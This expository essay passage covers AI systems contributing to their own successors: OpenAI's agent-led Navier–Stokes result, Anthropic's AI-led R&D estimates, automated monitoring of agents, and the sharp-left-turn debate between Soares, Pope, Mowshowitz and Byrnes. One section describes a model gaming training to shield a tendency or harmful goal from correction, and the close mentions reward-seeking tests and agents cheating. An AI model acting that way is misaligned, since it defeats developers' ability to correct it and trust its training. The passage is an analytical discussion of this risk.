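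Messages within a group resemble horizontal transmission between peers, while agents that had not worked on the earlier problem inherited its solution. Staff also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. Findings recorded as text could remain available after the switch.

While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the pieces of words in which language models write. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents did a great deal of work for each thing they shared. In Rogers's model, copying is useful only if someone is still making discoveries, which suggests why this work helps. Keeping the groups apart before pooling their findings also gave the project more independent approaches. But OpenAI reports no comparison with an equally large group that didn't share, so it is unclear how much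 of the success came from sharing and how much from a stronger model or more computing power. Executives put the project's cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The project also received outside information. It began after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Such news gives researchers a reason to try the problems, even without any hint of a method. OpenAI later learned that the rumour was about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity.

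OpenAI says its staff and agents did not see the pair's work before its public release. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, the models would have inherited from people who never meant to teach them. Axios notes that the dispute over credit raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

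Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents found the argument, while people chose the problem, how many agents to use, which versions to try and when to pool results.

### How much AI research AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI contributes to building its successors. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company estimated Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses a six-level scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At the highest, AI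 also identifies the problem and puts the solution into use without human involvement. Anthropic found no area of its work at that level.

The figure therefore measures who carries out the work more than who decides what is worth doing. It is also a rough estimate, because Anthropic's own models rated records of the company's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

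Supervision has become partly automatic too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, and software screened all their actions, blocking about one decision in 47,000. According to Mint, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. Human oversight therefore depends heavily on how well the software ranks the cases.

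METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is making research faster. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data. Outsiders can't fully check the report's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Employees using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive. Their estimate is much higher than 1.9, perhaps because they overestimate the help they get or because much of it goes to work that doesn't determine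 how fast the models improve. The strongest model was also new, so its full effect may not yet have reached the benchmarks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The passages he quotes from the assessment are more cautious, attributing the acceleration mainly to AI assisting people, though they report signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace of development could increase further.

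### How a model could influence its successors

An AI system could also affect what later versions inherit without editing any code. Reinforcement learning scores behaviour, not motives, so a model that gives the rewarded answer only to protect another tendency from change will score as well as one that gives it for the intended reason. Training may then leave the protected tendency in place. Ofria's self-copying programs passed their test after evolution had produced the necessary behaviour, but a language model might work out such a strategy in advance.

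A model in training might believe that the expected answer to a question is wrong, but reason that giving it anyway would prevent training from weakening its honesty. A model could use the same reasoning to protect a harmful goal. It might also be wrong about what its developers want, and then even a well-meant attempt to help would make the mistake harder to correct.

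## Whether culture's effect on humans predicts a sudden jump in AI

The self-editing agents tested so far have improved in modest steps, but human history leads some writers to expect a much larger jump. People living 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they made stone tools, while their descendants have built nuclear weapons and landed on the Moon. If human abilities could grow that much with so little change in the brain, perhaps AI could also leap ahead with little warning.

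### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, called such a leap a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). In his scenario, an AI system becomes good at subjects far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, while the methods that kept it behaving as its developers intended stop working. A rapid rise in ability is therefore not a sharp left turn if those methods keep working.

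Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it worked through feelings such as hunger and sexual desire. Humans eventually became clever enough to plan how to have as many descendants as possible, but they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving. Their abilities extended to situations their ancestors never faced, but their behaviour moved away from what selection had favoured.

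Soares expects the same of AI because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately, whereas nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards those of its developers. The system wouldn't have to redesign itself, since humans overtook other animals without being able to alter their own brains. He mentioned the objection that humans owe their advantage to culture, and that an AI surrounded by existing human culture couldn't gain the same advantage over people, but he chose not to argue the point.

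### Two explanations of human success

One explanation is that individual humans are better at reasoning. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) argues in *The Cognitive Niche* that people use an understanding of cause and effect to overcome the defences of plants and animals. A hunter can invent a new trap in an afternoon, but the prey needs many generations to evolve a defence. Pinker gives the example of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon, who smoke armadillos out of their burrows. When the hunters had dug several holes without reaching one animal, one of them pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot to find out where to dig.

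Comparisons between species give this explanation some support. *Animal and human innovation* reports that birds and primates with relatively larger brains innovate more often, and human brains are about three times the size of other apes'. But Pinker also gives language and cooperation a large role, and notes that the armadillo hunters had inherited some of their methods.

The other explanation is cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps earlier improvements and adds its own. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this to a ratchet, a device that turns forwards but doesn't slip back. Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna describe a society as a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains that, in this view, innovations come from many people learning from one another and recombining ideas, and needn't depend on one inventor, just as a thought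 doesn't depend on one neuron.

Stranded explorers provide some of the best-known evidence. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out for the Arctic with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) point out in *The cultural niche* that the Netsilik had lived there for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived with his crew.

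The Polar Inuit of Greenland show how a population can lose technology it has accumulated. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed their older, more knowledgeable members. For about 40 years the survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, though they remembered that these had existed. They adopted them again as soon as Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862, and their new kayaks resembled the visitors' wide ones rather than the slim ones of their neighbours in West Greenland. The survivors had been clever and had known what they wanted, but that had not been enough to recreate the designs. Henrich's model of Tasmania describes a similar loss.

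People can also depend on knowledge they don't understand. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which causes serious harm over time even in amounts too small to taste. A sensible cook who shortened the long preparation that removes it would notice nothing wrong for years. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, cite manioc as a case where people have to follow tradition over their own reasoning.

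These cases show that intelligence isn't enough to live in the Arctic, but they don't show that it is unimportant. Nobody has shown that a chimpanzee raised by the Netsilik could learn to make a parka. Experiments with children and apes come closer to separating the effects of intelligence and culture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half on a wide range of tasks. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, but better than both ape species on social ones. This suggests that skills for learning from others develop early in humans, but it doesn't show that adult humans and apes would reason equally well without culture.

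Dean and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward. Chimpanzees and capuchins rarely got past the first stage, according to Science News' *Kids flex cultural muscles*, even though their groups were larger. Children who reached the later stages tended to teach, imitate and share rewards. However, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) found that children could also solve the last stage alone. The puzzle box results are therefore good evidence that children learned socially in ways the other animals didn't, but weaker evidence that the groups achieved something no child could have achieved alone.

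Intelligence and culture probably reinforced each other, since bigger brains make it easier to learn from others, and a larger stock of knowledge makes learning more valuable. The process may also have been gradual. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces cumulative culture to a stepwise change in how early humans lived, including frequent movement between camps and cooperation with people outside the family.

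If a small improvement in individual brains produced the human leap, a small improvement in an AI model might produce another. If culture produced it, a similar leap in AI would depend on whether AI systems also learn a lot that they fail to pass on.

### Pope's argument that the leap can't recur

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts the cultural explanation and argues that it makes the human case a bad guide to AI. Pope begins with an ordinary animal species, whose members learn throughout their lives. When they die, almost all of that learning disappears, and only a slightly different mix of genes remains.

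To estimate the waste, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one update in that time. Even if culture keeps only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

The calculation shows how large the waste could be, but it is very rough. An update in a brain does not hold the same amount of knowledge as a change in a population's genes, and many people learn the same things. The calculation also only assumes that culture keeps a ten-thousandth of what people learn. If it kept a billionth, culture would be barely faster than genes.

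On this account, human progress could accelerate suddenly without any sudden improvement in the brain. Brains had been improving gradually, but this made little difference while each generation had to start learning from scratch. Once culture let people build on what their predecessors had learned, learning, which is much faster than selection, replaced it as the main source of new abilities.

Pope thinks AI training has no waste on this scale to remove. To copy evolution, a developer would have to train a network for a billion steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one long training run, in which each update builds on the last. They use some to choose designs and settings, but Pope doubted that OpenAI had used as much computing power to tune GPT-4 as it had for the final run. Some experimental methods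 put one learning process inside another. One used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner process, yet later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of that process.

Developers do lose the training that went into earlier models when they start a new one from random weights. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + …, or about 11 per cent of what the newest one uses, so even perfect reuse would add little. With a threefold increase the figure would be 50 per cent, which is still tiny compared with the gain from human culture.

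Pope concludes that evolution is no reason to expect a sharp left turn. He compares treating evolution as a warning to studying a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers would never do this, so they can learn almost nothing from it.

Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly in two other ways. AI systems could do AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also gather new data to train on, for example by running biology experiments faster than human scientists. He expects either process to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, and to leave developers time to test safety methods. He listed eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expected none of the advances to seriously undermine any of the methods. He considers gathering new data the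 riskier process, because training data shape a model's values more than the model's design does.

### Whether evolution is still evidence

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's conclusion is too strong. He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would reasonably treat that as evidence against a sudden jump in AI, so the jump that humans did make must be at least some evidence for one in AI.

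In a comment on the essay, Pope replied that culture would have caused the human jump whether or not learning systems in general tend to leap. If that is right, the human jump isn't evidence for or against a general tendency. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the tendency exists. If the human jump was certain either way, learning about it leaves the figure at 20 per cent. But if the jump was certain with the tendency and had only a 50 per cent chance without it, the figure rises to 33 per cent, because 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

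Pope's claim that evolution provides "no evidence" therefore requires near certainty about why the human jump happened, which is hard to defend given the competing explanations. Boyd and colleagues accept that other animals also have simple traditions, so the ability to pass on some learning is not enough to explain why only humans made that jump. It is more reasonable to say that evolution provides weak evidence and that facts about AI itself should count for much more.

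Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes to rapid progress resemble culture more than Pope allows. AI systems that improve AI training are like people who work out better ways to teach, and systems that gather training data are like parents who choose what their children learn. If AI could do a human researcher's job much faster and in many copies, he sees no reason why research couldn't accelerate by orders of magnitude. He imagines AI speeding up the work for a few years, followed by months in which people are mostly uninvolved. He considers this "sharp enough" compared with the millennia of farming and the centuries of industry.

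Pope answered that a fast advance isn't a sharp left turn unless safety methods also fail. He added that a model can improve by training on its own best answers only while there is a reliable way to tell which answers are better. Chess and formal proofs have such a test, but most scientific theories and military strategies don't, so the scores used to pick the best answers in those fields eventually stop matching real quality.

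### Whether AI has an unused gain of its own

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that a jump may still be ahead. In his view, progress requires producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and continuing to build on them. Pope's argument is mostly about passing ideas on, which language models already do well.

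Byrnes illustrates the rest with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, despite having no new data and no computer to check their proofs. They can do this because they have a sense of which ideas fit together, which Byrnes calls discernment, and it improves with practice. Discernment works in any subject, so it could take an AI beyond the fields where automatic tests exist.

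Writing in early 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models had very little of this full combination. A person who notices a mistake can permanently change what they believe, and scientists remove discredited ideas from textbooks. A model could correct itself within a conversation, but the correction lasted only if it entered later training. This is the same barrier between use and training, so AI may have a smaller version of the waste Pope found in animals.

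The size of this unused gain depends on how much models learn in use. Let *T* be what a model learns in training, and *U* the further useful knowledge that all its working copies gain, counting each discovery once. If successors inherit a fraction *k* of *U*, each generation starts with *T* + *kU* of new knowledge. Keeping all of *U* instead of none multiplies that new knowledge by 1 + *U*/*T*. On Pope's figures for animals, taking genetic change as *T*, *U*/*T* is about a billion. Nobody has measured it for AI. If it is a tenth, keeping all of *U* would speed up progress by 10 per cent, and if it is ten, progress would be 11 times as fast. The number of working agents is a poor guide to this ratio, because thousands of copies that separately discover the same software fault add only one discovery to *U*.

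Pope compared the computing power that developers spend on different parts of training, which provides little evidence about *U*. His argument rules out a repeat of the human jump within a training run, but not a jump that comes from retaining what agents learn while they work.

Byrnes also expects more than one burst of progress. He imagines a designer, Ev, who gives early humans drives suited to life in Africa and returns after 100,000 years. She finds video games, ice cream and birth control, which all follow from the drives she chose but would have been hard for her to predict. She would probably be even more surprised after another 100,000 years, because people are still inventing things. An AI that kept making discoveries could likewise reach situations in which nobody had tested its goals. Unlike Ev, developers can watch their systems and intervene, which Byrnes accepts is an important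 difference.

### What the predictions look like in late 2026

| Writer | Expected source of a jump | Expected speed | Would safety methods keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Reasoning ability that carries over to new fields | Sudden | No, unless researchers solve the problem first |
| Pope | AI-led research, or AI systems that gather their own data | Possibly fast, but a smaller jump than culture gave humans | Probably |
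| Mowshowitz | The same two processes | Years, then months | Present methods will break down |
| Byrnes | Open-ended learning in any field | More gradual than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years | Uncertain, but he leans towards no |

Agents' memory has improved since Byrnes wrote. The bank's customer-service agent, which did better with its own filtered notes, had all three of Byrnes's ingredients on a small scale, in a setting with automatic feedback. But in mid-2026 many deployed agents still kept nothing they learned at work, which wasted much of *U*.

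Agents have also become better at building on one another's discoveries, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, though staff helped pool the findings. Those agents found their argument before another model wrote the full computer-checked proof, so they must have had some ability to judge unfinished ideas. Byrnes thought AI lacked something close to this ability in mathematics. Liu's chains of agents showed that sharing through short notes is still wasteful.

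These results support Byrnes's claim that an unused gain exists, but the gains researchers have measured are far below 100,000-fold. The experiments were also small, and none pooled everything a widely used model's copies learned over several months, which would be a much better test of how large *U* is.

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had recently accelerated about 1.9-fold. A 100,000-fold acceleration would take almost 16 more doublings. The acceleration Pope expected when AI contributes more than people may still be to come, because Anthropic estimated that people still led most of its research in August 2026. Mowshowitz and Byrnes would also expect a moderate speed-up at this stage, so it doesn't yet favour any of the three views.

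There is less evidence on whether safety methods will keep up. The tests of o3 and Olmo 3 for reward-seeking gave conflicting results, and AIDE²'s final agent cheated less often than the original. None of this looks like a sudden failure, but Soares warned in 2022 that systems would seem to become better behaved before a sharp left turn. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without such a turn. He didn't specify the thresholds, so it's unclear whether solving a problem like Navier–Stokes would count.
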